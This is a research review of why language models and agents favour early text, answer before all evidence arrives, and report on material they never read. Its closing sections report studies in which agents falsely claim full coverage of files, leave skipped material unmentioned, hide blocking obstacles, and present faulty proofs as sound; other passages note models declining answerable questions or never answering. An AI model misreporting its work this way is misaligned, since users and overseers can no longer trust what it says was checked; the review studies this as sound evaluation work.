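The clearest skew is in the data that developers use to train search models. MS MARCO, a standard collection, pairs queries from Microsoft's Bing search engine with web passages that answer them. In *Understanding Performance of Long-Document Ranking Models through Comprehensive Evaluation and Leaderboarding*, Boytsov, Akinpelu and colleagues (2022) traced these passages back to their pages and found that 86% started within the first 477 tokens. The average page had about 1,400 tokens, so an even spread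 would have put far fewer there. Many pages had changed since the collection was made, so the team had to match passages approximately and could place only about 85% of them. But the figure was very similar, 84%, in a related dataset where crowd workers marked the relevant passages by hand. A later version of the paper, *Positional Bias in Long-Document Ranking* (2025), found an early skew in four collections of long documents and six that researchers usually treat as short.

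These figures cover only part of a chatbot's training text. The rest includes code, books and forum threads, which may be much less front-loaded.

### Learning to look at the first sentence

Ko, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Look at the First Sentence*, showed how easily a model can pick up the habit of looking for answers in one place. They trained BERT, an early language model, on questions about Wikipedia passages from the SQuAD dataset, using only questions whose answers were in the first sentence. It scored 37.5 out of 100 on the full test, compared with 85.1 when trained on the same number of randomly chosen questions. The model trained on first-sentence answers scored 85.8 when the answer was in the first sentence and 12.1 when it came later.

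BiDAF, an older network that is not a transformer, did even worse when the answer came later in the passage, scoring 4.3. The transformer design therefore can't be the only cause of this habit. Shuffling the sentences in the training passages brought BERT's score back up to 81.9.

Another result in the same paper counts against the web-text hypothesis. About a third of the answers in the full SQuAD training set are in the first sentence, yet BERT trained on all of it scored 88.7 on questions with first-sentence answers and 88.6 on the rest. The severe bias came from an extreme skew, and ordinary web text is probably closer to this moderate one, which produced no visible bias.

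### When search models start to favour openings

In *Dwell in the Beginning* (2024), Coelho, Martins and colleagues followed one search model through its training. They started from T5-base, whose encoder (the part that reads the text) has no causal mask, and trained it in three stages. First, it filled in missing words in 8 billion tokens of MS MARCO web pages. Then, in contrastive pre-training, it learned to give similar embeddings to two random stretches of the same page and different embeddings to stretches of different pages. Finally, it learned to match MS MARCO queries with pages.

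After the first stage, the model filled in missing words about equally well everywhere on a page, and its embeddings showed no noticeable bias toward the opening. The bias appeared after the second stage and grew in the third. To measure its effect on search, the team moved the relevant passage within its page for 1,130 queries. Compared with leaving the page unchanged, the model ranked pages better when the passage was at the very start and worse when it was anywhere else. RepLLaMA, a search model with 7 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

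Coelho and his co-authors suggest that the model had adapted to the inverted pyramid. Front-loaded data are an obvious explanation for the third stage, since the relevant passage starts a median of 746 characters into an MS MARCO page. In the second stage, though, the stretches of text came from random places, so the procedure did not favour openings. The team infers that the structure of the pages favoured them, but did not test this by rearranging the pages.

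That inference has a weakness, because in the second stage the model was trained only on stretches covering 10% to 50% of a page, and most of these would have begun below any headline or lead paragraph. The first stage also counts against the simplest version of the hypothesis, because the model was trained on the same web pages and developed no preference for openings. The bias appeared only when it had to compress a text into a single embedding.

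Boytsov and colleagues found another sign that the training data matter. They built a collection in which the relevant passage always starts after the first 512 tokens and tested models trained on MS MARCO. One of these, MOSAIC, scored 0.120 on a scale where 1 means that the right document always comes first and random ordering gives 0.052. After training on 50,000 queries from the new collection, it scored 0.397, so the network could learn to use late passages. However, some of the improvement may have come from the model getting used to the documents, which were random passages stitched together.

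### Eight models, four arrangements of the evidence

Yu and colleagues tested the effect of the training data directly in May 2026. They built four training sets from their Wikipedia queries, each with about 41,000 examples and the same mix of document lengths. The passage that answered the query was always in the first third of the document in one set, the middle third in another, and the last third in another. The fourth set drew equally on all three positions.

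They then trained eight models on each set, producing 32 search models. BERT, Longformer and two sizes of ModernBERT had no causal mask, while GPT-2, BLOOM, Qwen3-0.6B and a version of TinyLlama without position encoding had one.

In all eight, the bias followed the data. The table shows how well Qwen3-0.6B, after search training entirely in English, found the right text for 66,639 questions that people wrote in Korean. A score of 1 is perfect, and the columns show how many characters into the text the answer began.

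| Training evidence | 0–99 | 100–199 | 200–299 | 300–399 | 400–499 | 500+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginning | 0.639 | 0.481 | 0.389 | 0.366 | 0.337 | 0.300 |
| Middle | 0.420 | 0.607 | 0.576 | 0.434 | 0.390 | 0.341 |
| End | 0.351 | 0.421 | 0.589 | 0.667 | 0.654 | 0.604 |
| Even | 0.621 | 0.630 | 0.634 | 0.602 | 0.584 | 0.528 |

The results in the top row look just like a headline reader's. Those in the third row show the opposite tendency, even though they come from the same network with the same pretraining.

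The beginnings and ends of articles may contain different kinds of material, so the team also moved the same passage to the beginning, middle and end of its document. In the two models they tested this way, the passage's position accounted for 67% to 98% of the variation in average scores after skewed training, and at most 2% after balanced training.

Balanced training reduced position sensitivity, measured by the PSI, by 56% to 87% relative to the worst of each model's three skewed versions. Real search data are skewed towards openings, so the version trained on beginnings is a more useful comparison. Relative to that version, the reduction was still 52% to 87% on SQuAD-PosQ, the only one of the three position benchmarks on which all eight models were tested.

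### The shortcut explanation

Yu and his co-authors explain their results as shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a feature that works during training but isn't what the task is about. A search model learns to place a query's embedding close to the right document's and far from the others. If the answer is always near the start of the document, giving the start extra weight brings the two embeddings closer, so training reinforces that weighting. The extra weight hurts as often as it helps if the answer could be anywhere, and the model then has to rely on content.

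They derived four predictions from this account:

- Reversing the link between position and relevance should reverse the bias. It did, as the table shows. When the team cut documents into five parts and reversed their order, the three models in this test also favoured information that had moved into the position they had trained on.
- Removing the link should even out the scores without lowering the average much. On SQuAD-PosQ, balanced training gave the highest average for five of the eight models and came within 0.007 of the highest for the others.
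- The preference should be visible in the embeddings as well as in the search results. This was clear in five models. GPT-2's embeddings matched the query best when the answer was at the very end, whichever of the three skewed sets it had trained on.
- The data should override any tendency a model already has. Before search training, deleting the last third of a document changed Qwen3-0.6B's embedding about seven times as much as deleting the first third. After training on beginnings, deleting the first third had about nine times the effect of deleting the last. GPT-2's embeddings are again an exception.

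The first two predictions also follow from almost any theory in which models learn positions from data, so they give no particular reason to prefer the shortcut account, which the team calls a hypothesis. The experiment is much stronger evidence that the data can set the direction of the bias.

A model also needs a way to detect position. When the team removed BERT's position encoding, training on beginnings or ends no longer gave it a preference for either, although it could still search.

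### Balanced data as a remedy

Giving search models balanced training data, an obvious remedy for the bias, can lower their scores on standard tests. On FEVER, a fact-checking benchmark with most of its evidence near the start of documents, the models trained on beginnings averaged 0.491 and the balanced ones 0.357. On SciFact, a benchmark of scientific claims with more widely spread evidence, the balanced models did better, 0.393 to 0.351. A developer who picks models by benchmarks like FEVER will tend to keep the bias, which may be the right choice if users' documents have the same structure.

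Other attempts to change the data have been less successful. Boytsov and colleagues reported only limited success in their 2025 version. In *Positional Bias in Multimodal Embedding Models*, Wu and Albreiki (2025) trained Long-CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, on captions whose sentences had been shuffled. They then blanked out all but the first part of each test caption and moved that part from the beginning to the end. The share of captions for which the model ranked the right image first fell from 58% to 38%, compared with a fall from 58% to 28% when the model was trained on the usual captions.

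Shuffling removed about a third of the bias. The rest could come from the network's design, but the shuffled model may have inherited some of it from CLIP. Long-CLIP is a further-trained version of CLIP, which had already learned from ordinary captions.

Researchers can also correct the model without retraining it. In *Information Representation Fairness in Long-Document Embeddings*, Schuhmacher, Michail and colleagues (2026) joined three to six Wikipedia articles into one document and tried every order. Whichever article came first had the most influence on the embedding. In one of their two models, they traced this partly to attention that concentrated on early tokens. They then made that model spread its attention evenly over successive blocks of 128 tokens, which made the later articles easier to find. This method takes two passes through the model for each document, and it would be a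 poor choice for documents whose openings matter most.

Search models often select what a chatbot reads. Yu and his co-authors had Qwen3-8B, a text-generating model, answer questions using the top result from each of their Qwen3-0.6B search models. The PSI of its answers was 0.448 with the worst of the skewed search models and 0.104 with the balanced one. When the search missed the right text, the answers were worse than when Qwen3-8B got no text. A chatbot can therefore act like a headline reader because of its search tool, even if it uses every part of the text it receives equally well.

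### Favouring the start without front-loaded text

If the habit came only from text that puts the main point first, a model trained on material with no main point shouldn't have it. Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle: An Emergent Property from Information Retrieval Demands in LLMs*, trained two sizes of GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B from random starting values on lists of 64 random nouns. In one task, the models had to recall between one and seven words from the end of the list. In the other, they had to recall the whole list in any order, so every position mattered equally. The team shuffled the target answers so that the training examples did not favor starting with the first word.

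Models trained on the first task recalled words near the end of the list best, as the task required. Models trained to recall the whole list tended to start from the beginning, although they didn't have to. Training on both tasks gave the GPT-2 models the U-shaped accuracy curve, while Llama still recalled nearly everything.

This is good evidence against a purely textual explanation but weak evidence of headline reading. The models trained to recall everything were almost perfectly accurate, so their primacy came mainly from starting at the top of the list rather than from ignoring the bottom.

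The causal mask may explain the preference. An older recurrent network, which also processes words strictly in order, strongly preferred the start, while T5 was about equally likely to begin anywhere in the list. But T5 differs from GPT-2 in more than the mask, such as having a separate encoder and decoder, so the comparison doesn't isolate the mask's effect.

Coelho's team also used T5. The model showed no preference for openings after learning to recall random lists or fill in missing words, but it showed a strong one after learning to search web pages. GPT-2 tended to favour the start without seeing any web pages. It seems that a model can acquire a preference for openings from either its design or its training.

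The network's design and its training text also interact. Wu and colleagues' small networks favoured early items when the answer was equally likely to be anywhere in the list. They also trained networks on lists where the answer was always first or last. Networks with position encoding then favoured both ends of the list, a U-shaped curve that did not appear with any other training arrangement they tried. A network with a causal mask and no position encoding learned to favour the first item but not the last, even though both were equally useful. Causal networks may therefore learn to rely on openings more readily than on endings, so even mildly front-loaded text could strengthen a preference that the design already creates.

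### What would settle it for chatbots

The second claim is largely right for search models. Training data can set the direction of the bias, and the data developers commonly use favour openings. It is less certain that the bias comes from how people write web pages rather than from how researchers built collections like MS MARCO.

The claim that chatbots get the habit from web text is still an inference. Most chatbots barely favour openings when they look for a fact, so there isn't much of a habit to explain. The bias also varies between models that all learned from web text. In the five-language study by Menschikov and colleagues, Llama 3 8B consistently favoured the start and Qwen2.5-7B did not. *Beyond Early-Token Bias* (2025), a later version of that study, concludes that the bias depends mainly on the model. A habit common to all web text couldn't explain these differences, but developers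 use different mixtures of text, which could explain some of them.

Fact-finding tests don't measure how models handle conflicting statements, and web text might have more influence there. Given the bridge report, a model might rely on "No urgent defects" over page 41 because most texts in its training data open with a fair summary of the rest.

To settle the question, an experimenter could pretrain the same network three times on the same web pages, with the paragraphs in their normal order, shuffled within each page, or reversed. The experimenter would then test each model on documents in which an early statement conflicts with a later one, and repeat the test with the two statements swapped. If web text causes the bias towards openings, the bias should shrink in the shuffled model and shrink further or reverse in the model trained on reversed text. If the network's design causes it, all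 three models should behave alike. The comparison between shuffled and reversed text is the most informative, because both are hard to follow and they differ mainly in where the important paragraphs are.

Experiments that shuffled words instead of paragraphs suggest that this is feasible. *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis* (2021) tested models pretrained on text with scrambled word order, which did almost as well as normal models on a standard set of language tests. But *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)* (2022) found that such models still held some information about word order. Anyone who shuffles paragraphs should therefore check that the model can't identify the original opening, for example from a title or a date.

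Training after pretraining could add its own bias, for instance if most example questions have answers near the top of a document, or if raters reward answers that merely seem complete. Repeating Yu's experiment with a text-generating model would be much cheaper than pretraining three new models. It would show whether a chatbot can pick up the habit from later training, but not whether the chatbot had already learned the habit from the web.

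## Answering before the evidence is complete

A model can also go wrong because part of the text has not arrived yet. Bridge inspectors may send their report in instalments, and people often explain what they want over several messages. If the model answers before it has all the text, it has to guess the rest, and its guess stays in the conversation as the remaining text arrives.

### How an early answer goes wrong

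Suppose a user asks a model how long Jay needs to get ready for a snowball fight. In the next messages, the user adds that Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60. The model divides 60 by 20 and answers three hours, which assumes that none melt. The user then says in the last message that two melt every 15 minutes.

Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour but eight melt, so he gains only 12 an hour and needs 60/12 = 5 hours. A model might use the last message only to adjust its earlier answer of three hours, instead of starting again. It might reason that 24 snowballs melt in those three hours and that replacing them takes another 24/20 = 1.2 hours, for a total of 4.2 hours. This is wrong because snowballs keep melting during the extra time.

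The snowball problem comes from *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), in which Laban, Hayashi and colleagues cut 600 instructions into pieces like these. They tested 15 models on six tasks: writing Python functions, database queries and commands for other software, solving school maths problems, describing tables, and summarising sets of documents. Sometimes the model got the whole instruction at once, and sometimes a second model played the user and revealed at most one piece per message, starting with the general request. Nobody told the tested models that more would follow.

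Models performed 39% worse on average when the instructions came in pieces, and every model did worse on every task. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models tested, fell from 97.3% to 43.8% on database queries. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, declined about as much as the others. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) point out in the conference version of the paper that the scoring even favoured the split conversations, because a model could answer after every message and only its best attempt counted.

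Splitting an instruction into pieces might lose some of its meaning. To check this, the team put the pieces in a bulleted list and sent it as a single message. The models kept 95.1% of their original performance, so lost meaning explains little of the drop.

Repeating all the pieces at the end of a split conversation raised GPT-4o's score on four of the tasks from 59.1% to 76.6%, but it scored 90.9% when it got the joined list in a fresh conversation. The repeated pieces contained everything GPT-4o needed, so something earlier in the conversation must have lowered its score.

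### Lost ability or lost reliability

A lower average could mean that a model can no longer do some of the tasks, or that it does them less consistently. Laban and colleagues ran each instruction ten times to distinguish the two. They defined aptitude as the 90th percentile of the ten scores, which is close to the model's best, and unreliability as the distance between its good and bad runs:

aptitude = 90th percentile

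unreliability = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

Suppose a model always solves nine out of ten instructions and never solves the tenth, so it averages 90%, and splitting the instructions lowers that average to 60%. If the model now always solves six instructions and never solves the other four, its aptitude has fallen from 90 to 60 and its unreliability is still zero. But if it solves each of the same nine in only six or seven runs out of ten, its aptitude is still 90 and its unreliability has risen from 0 to 90.

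The real models were closer to the second case. On average, aptitude fell by 16% while unreliability rose by 112%, leaving a gap of about 50 points between good and bad runs of the same instruction. But these measures exaggerate the contrast. When answers are scored only as right or wrong, about two successes in ten runs are enough for a full aptitude score, so a model can fail most of the time without appearing to lose any ability.

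Even with the randomness of token choice at its lowest setting for both the model and the simulated user, unreliability remained about 30 points for the two models tested. Telling models in advance that the instructions might be incomplete raised performance by only about 1%. Laban and his co-authors advise users to start a new conversation and put everything they have said so far into the first message.

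### Why the earlier answer does damage

On the programming and maths tasks, models that made their first attempt in the first fifth of the conversation scored 30.9 on average, and those that made it in the last fifth scored 64.4. This is only a correlation, since some instructions may both lead a model to answer early and be harder to solve. But models also seem to have kept parts of their old answers, as correct programs written over several messages were 27% longer on average than correct programs written in one go.

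Two tasks in which performance did not drop support the same conclusion. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini translated a document just as well when it arrived two sentences at a time as when it arrived all at once, presumably because later sentences rarely change the translation of earlier ones. *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on guessing a city or an object from a series of clues. The models were about as accurate when the clues came in a dialogue as when they came in a summary. The dialogue contained only questions and answers about the clues, so the models had no earlier guesses of their own to stick to.

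Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, attribute the losses to a breakdown in communication between user and model. They added a go-between that rewrites the user's messages as explicit instructions, which considerably reduced the losses. Their account is compatible with the others, because a model given explicit instructions has less to guess. It also agrees with Laban's finding that the models hadn't lost much ability.

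Newer models have improved only a little. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, published in February 2026, Laban's team repeated the six tasks with models from GPT-5 onward and found a drop of 33%. Some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks. The Decoder says the 33% drop is relative to results with the joined pieces. The original drop on that measure was about 36%, so the improvement may be even smaller than it appears.

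These models predate GPT-6. Training can evidently remove most of the problem. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (*Found in Conversation*, 2026) trained small open models to respond to instructions split across several messages as they would to complete ones. After training, the models performed 92% to 100% as well as they did when given the full instructions in one message.

### Medical cases told piece by piece

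In Laban's experiment, the models could reasonably treat the first message as complete. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ruled this out in *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis* by instructing models to wait until they had enough information. Their benchmark, MINT, splits 1,035 medical cases into pieces such as the patient's history, the examination and the laboratory results. Eleven models saw the question and the possible diagnoses first, and could answer at any point and change their answer later.

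More than 55% of the answers came within the first two turns. Med42-70B, a medical model, answered after seeing only the question, with no information about the patient, 99.9% of the time, compared with 5.9% for GPT-5-mini and 3.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The table shows accuracy in percent on MedQA, the largest of the five sets of cases. The "question last" column comes from a second version of the test, which gave the models the question only after the whole case. The accuracy figures for the first and last answers exclude cases that a model never answered.

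| Model | Whole case at once | First answer | Last answer | Question last | Never answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 95.5 | 76.5 | 94.8 | 95.0 | 0.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94.1 | 87.7 | 93.2 | 91.2 | 21.7 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.0 | 61.4 | 88.8 | 86.0 | 0.2 |
| Med42-70B | 86.3 | 38.5 | 68.3 | 79.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 53.3 | 36.2 | 29.8 | 50.2 | 27.2 |

GPT-5-mini's first answers were much worse than its last ones. It changed a wrong answer to a right one in 20.0% of cases and a right answer to a wrong one in only 1.7%. Its final accuracy was almost exactly the same as when it saw the question last, so answering early had little effect on the final result. By contrast, the students in Ecker's study still scored lower after a misleading headline, even though they had the whole article.

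Answering early hurt some other models more. Med42-70B also corrected many of its mistakes, but its final answers were still about 11 points less accurate than when the question came last. Qwen2.5-3B changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most accurate at its first answer, partly because it waited longer, but in more than a fifth of the MedQA cases it never answered, even after seeing the whole case. When the question came last, it failed to answer only 2.0% of the time. Asking the question last is therefore an easy remedy for both answering too early and not answering at all, at least when the user knows that more text is coming.

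GPT-5-mini's recovery seems to conflict with Laban's conclusion that models which take a wrong turn don't recover. The difference may lie in what the models had to revise. In MINT, an old answer is just a choice from a list, and the model loses nothing by dropping it, whereas in Laban's tasks it is often a program or a query, which the model tends to edit instead of starting again. A model that has drafted a long assessment of the bridge after three instalments is in the same position as the models in Laban's tasks, so it may do better to start afresh than to update its draft.

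### Laboratory results as a trigger

Fang and colleagues also tested whether some kinds of evidence make a model more likely to answer. They presented cases to GPT-5-mini over ten turns and changed only when the laboratory results appeared: at turn 2, 5 or 10. The model gave its first answer on the same turn as the results in 75.0% of cases when they appeared at turn 2, 13.9% at turn 5 and 8.3% at turn 10.

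The last two figures are low partly because the model had often answered before the results arrived. A better comparison would be how often it answered at turn 2 when the results were not there. Still, 75% is high for a model whose first answer came, on average, between the third and fourth turns of a similar nine-turn test.

The effect was stronger for diseases that doctors diagnose mainly from laboratory tests, such as infections and hormonal disorders. For these, 88.0% of first answers came immediately after early results, compared with 45.5% for other diseases. The difference is uncertain because these percentages fit a sample of only 36 cases, 25 diagnosed mainly from laboratory tests and 11 others.

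Answering after a decisive test can be good judgement, but Fang and her co-authors report that early laboratory results led to considerably more errors for diseases whose diagnosis depends less on them. A laboratory value seems to work like a headline here, because it looks conclusive even when it doesn't settle the question. Position alone can't explain this, because the researchers also put other information at turn 2 of the conversation.

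### Do models notice that something is missing?

Someone who uploads half a contract by mistake needs the model to notice that the rest is missing. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a context as sufficient if it supports a plausible answer to the question. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to tell which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. If the text adds that Ali took a train to Marseille, the context becomes sufficient.

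One study found that models declined to answer less often when they were given documents. Gemini 1.5 Pro declined 100% of questions without documents but only 18.6% with them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate fell from 84.1% to 52%. Much of this drop is appropriate, since many of the documents contained the answer. But when the documents did not contain it, the models still often gave a wrong answer instead of declining.

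When asked only whether a context was sufficient, Gemini 1.5 Pro was right for 93% of 115 difficult examples. So, as with spin in medical abstracts, a model may be able to detect a fault in a text yet fail to act on it while answering. Declining every time the context is insufficient would go too far, since the stronger models were still right in 35% to 62% of such cases, sometimes because they already knew the answer and sometimes by luck.

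Language models have trouble noticing missing text even when they have the complete version for comparison, which a user who uploads half a contract does not provide. Willison quotes results from AbsenceBench, a test in which models had to identify what someone had removed from a copy of a text. GPT-4.1 scored 54.3 out of 100 on poems and 36.2 on changes to computer code.

More recent studies remove the right answer from a multiple-choice question and let the model decline to answer. Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, tested five models, including GPT-5, on 500 medical questions in this way. The models differed considerably in how often they declined, and some kept choosing wrong answers with high confidence. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight newer models on Arctic science. Removing the right answer raised the rate of declining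 by only 5 points on average, and the increase was statistically reliable for just two of the models.

This is an imperfect test of partial reading. The question is complete, and a model that works out the right answer but can't find it in the list should answer "none of these", not "insufficient information". The Arctic results also show how much models differ in their general willingness to answer. With the right answer available, ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never declined, the Claude models declined 36% to 49% of the time, and ChatGPT Astra declined 63% of the time. Because some models often decline even when the right answer is available, a high rate of declining doesn't prove that a model has detected missing information.

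Clear instructions can reduce unsupported answers. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini gave no unsupported answers in a test of 50 questions when told to decline if they lacked evidence, but they also declined 10% of the questions they could have answered. MINT's models did not follow a similar instruction to wait, perhaps because a medical case always contains some evidence and the model has to judge whether it is enough.

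### How confident the models are

Confidence should rise as evidence comes in. Zhang tested this with guessing games, asking models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 after each clue. In the city game, Llama 3.1 70B guessed correctly 18.6% of the time, and its stated confidence differed from its accuracy by about 66 points on average, which implies an average confidence of roughly 84%. For the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, the gap was 75 points, and confidence tended to fall slightly as clues accumulated.

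Zhang and colleagues got better results when they instead asked the 8B model whether the clues left only one possible answer, and used the probability it gave to "yes". The gap between this probability and the model's accuracy fell to 35 points, and the probability usually rose with each clue. Someone reading a model's verdict on an unfinished report may therefore learn more by asking "Could anything still missing change this?" than "How sure are you?"

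Another way to measure confidence is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. *LLMs as Implicit Imputers* (van Buuren, 2026) tested GPT-4o-mini by asking it questions about Wikipedia paragraphs ten times each, with anywhere from none to all of the paragraph provided. One question asked what AFC stood for in a paragraph about the Super Bowl. Without the paragraph, the model answered with some version of "Asian Football Confederation" every time, but the right answer was "American Football Conference". It had assumed a likely meaning, and nothing in its answers showed that it was guessing.

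The model was consistently wrong like this for 41 of 400 paragraphs. For 175 others, its answers varied when it had no text, which is a useful warning sign, but a user who asks only once will not see it. In a subset of 148 questions that depended on the text, accuracy fell to 5%, while the most common answer still made up 52% of the ten attempts. That level of agreement is notable, but the low accuracy is no surprise, because Van Buuren chose the subset partly for the model's poor performance without the text.

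These confidence results come from older or smaller models. Tahermazandarani and colleagues report that GPT-5 was slightly underconfident on ordinary medical questions, so overconfidence is not universal. Adding notes that warned the case might be incomplete barely changed its accuracy, but the notes didn't remove any information, so this result doesn't show how GPT-5 would react if information were missing.

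There is evidence that models often answer too soon, and that the confidence of several older models hardly depends on how much they have read. This doesn't establish the third claim in the comparison with headline readers, that models are confident when early or prominent text misleads them, because none of these studies measured confidence separately for cases in which the opening pointed to the wrong answer. Researchers could test the claim with MINT by asking for a confidence rating with each answer, then comparing cases where the first pieces suggest the wrong diagnosis with cases where they suggest the right one.

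## Agents that open part of the material and report on all of it

An agent with a folder of files has access to all the evidence from the start, but it has to choose which files to open. It may stop after a few and still write its report as if it had read them all.

### How an agent reads

The agent that has to judge the bridge from a summary and nine annexes usually starts by listing the files, which gives it their names but not their contents. It may then search the folder for the word "crack". The search program goes through every file, but only the matching lines enter the agent's context window. The agent opens a passage around a promising line, perhaps searches again, and at some point decides that it has enough information. If annex 7 describes a "fractured bearing" without using the word "crack", the search finds nothing there, and the agent may never open that annex.

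The agent then guesses what annex 7 says from the file's name, the summary or what the model learned in training, and readers can mistake such guesses for research. The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know* describes an experiment in which leading search agents mostly used the web to confirm answers they already had, and did much worse on questions that went beyond their knowledge.

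### Five reviews that fit in the context window

An agent overclaims when it reports work, such as reading a file, that its own record shows it did not do. In September 2026, Smyth and colleagues used OverclaimBench, a set of five review tasks, to measure how often agents overclaim. Agents had to audit a billing service's security, review a cloud system's configuration, decide whether a payments service was ready for release, vet 240 mathematical proofs, and plan a software team's work from 519 documents. Each agent delivered a one-page brief and was told in the prompt to explain what its review had covered.

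The largest task was about 381,000 tokens, or 76% of the smallest context window among the eight proprietary models, so those models could have loaded every file. The team didn't check this for the four open-weight models, and can't rule out that context limits affected them.

Each of the twelve models did each task 20 times, except Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused the three tasks involving code. In 67.9% of the 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened.

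The real shortfall is larger, because a file counted as touched if the agent saw even one line of it. Agents read every line in only 19.3% of runs. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol said it had read all 240 proofs after reading 57% of their lines. The run still counted as full coverage because the agent had seen part of each proof.

However, an agent may not need to open every file to write a one-page brief, and Smyth and his co-authors accept that targeted searches can be legitimate for these tasks. The unopened files are therefore less worrying than what the agents said about them.

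### What the agents told their users

In 80.4% of the incomplete runs, the agent either claimed full coverage (52.8%) or did not mention the gap (27.5%). The table's first column of figures shows percentages of all runs, and the other three show percentages of the incomplete runs.

| Model | Touched every file | Claimed full coverage | Left the gap unsaid | Admitted the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
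| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25 | 64 | 19 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 59 | 0 | 41 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 74 | 2 | 25 |
| Grok-4.6 | 18 | 10 | 66 | 24 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22 | 56 | 40 | 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 18 | 34 | 56 | 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41 | 58 | 37 | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 55 | 30 | 15 |
| GLM-5.3 | 40 | 52 | 13 | 35 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40 | 58 | 8 | 33 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33 | 63 | 22 | 15 |
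| Qwen3.8-27B | 43 | 74 | 9 | 18 |

The misleading share, which counts both false claims and failures to mention skipped material, ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Grok-4.6 seldom made a false claim but usually didn't mention what it had skipped. Gemini's zero in the first column comes only from the proofs and the planning task, which had the most files.

In one extreme case, Claude Sonnet 5 opened only one of the 240 proofs but reported that it had read them all in full. Other reports were misleading even though every sentence was true. GPT-5.6 Terra correctly wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments service, but it had seen the contents of only 136. The agents could always have reported honestly, as Opus 5 did in one run when it wrote that it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line and named a group of 113 unread ones as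 the main gap in its review.

Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, sorted the incomplete runs into these categories. The team had it judge each run eight times, and all eight verdicts agreed for 91.1% of the runs. Most of the disagreements were over whether a report had made a false claim or kept silent, so they hardly affect the 80.4% figure. This agreement shows that the judge was consistent, but it doesn't establish that its verdicts were correct.

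OpenAI's announcement *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports a related problem. In two tests, these models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this "blocker deception". Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduce it. Failing to find a file is different from never trying to open it, but either way the user isn't told that the agent didn't read it.

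### What partial reading costs

Agents reported 83.2% of the planted defects whose evidence they had read but only 1.8% of the others, which shows how little guesswork achieves.

Agents that falsely claimed full coverage missed 58.2% of the defects in their tasks, compared with 32.4% for agents that had touched every file. The false claim may not explain the difference, because the two groups of runs contain different mixes of tasks. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, 76.8%, but their users knew the review was incomplete. The higher rate is partly because many of these admissions came from the proof review, where the defects were hardest to spot.

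Agents sometimes misreported even material they had read. The team gave a model one defective proof and asked it to sign off on it. In some runs the model approved the proof and reported the faulty step in corrected form, as though the file had contained the correct version. The faulty step was also the only one without a justification, yet in these runs the model reported that every step had one. Smyth and his co-authors suggest that the model recognised a familiar argument and reconstructed it instead of checking the text. They present this as an interpretation, since an agent can also read a defect and lose track of it before writing its report.

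### Dividing the work among subagents

An agent can hand parts of a task to subagents, which are further copies of a model that read some of the files and report back. In a separate experiment with six Claude and GPT models, Smyth's team required subagents in 600 runs and forbade them in another 600.

Requiring subagents raised the average share of files touched from 86.9% to 97.3% and the share of defects reported from 49.9% to 69.6%. The number of incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195, but the share of those that were misleading rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. The team concludes that delegation doesn't make agents more honest.

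That conclusion is fair for incomplete reviews, but a user who receives a report doesn't know in advance whether the review was complete. Across all runs, delegation reduced misleading reports from 276 to 183 out of 600, so the average report became more trustworthy. The remaining incomplete reviews may also have been harder to report honestly, because the main agent may not know if a subagent skips two files and doesn't mention it. Smyth and his co-authors note that Anthropic has acknowledged that Opus 5 sometimes passes on subagents' claims without verifying them.

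The instruction that forbade subagents also told the agent to do all of the work itself. With this instruction, Opus 5's incomplete reviews fell to 28 in 100, from 61 in 100 in the main experiment, where it had not used subagents either. GPT-5.6 Sol's fell from 59 to 47. This suggests that a sentence in the prompt can make an agent read considerably more, although the team did not set up this comparison and something else may have differed between the experiments.

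### Search agents that leave conditions unchecked

Agents that search the web also stop with work undone. In *When Is Enough Not Enough?*, Ko, Kim and colleagues (2026) call this illusory completion, where an agent treats a question as solved although it hasn't established every condition in it. Suppose someone asks for a bridge that opened in the 1930s, crosses a tidal river and closed for repairs in 2019. An agent might find a bridge that meets the first two conditions and name it without checking whether it closed for repairs in 2019.

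The team collected 215 questions that each had at least three independent conditions. For every run, a separate model kept a ledger of whether the search results supported each condition and whether the agent believed it was met. Four patterns kept recurring, sometimes in the same run:

- Bare assertion: the agent states that a condition is met without any evidence.
- Overlooked refutation: the search results contradict a condition, but the agent keeps its answer, much as agents in *TreasuryQA Bench* reported printed totals that their own checks had contradicted.
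- Stagnation: the agent repeats searches that add nothing, then answers anyway.
- Premature exit: the agent answers without ever addressing one of the conditions.

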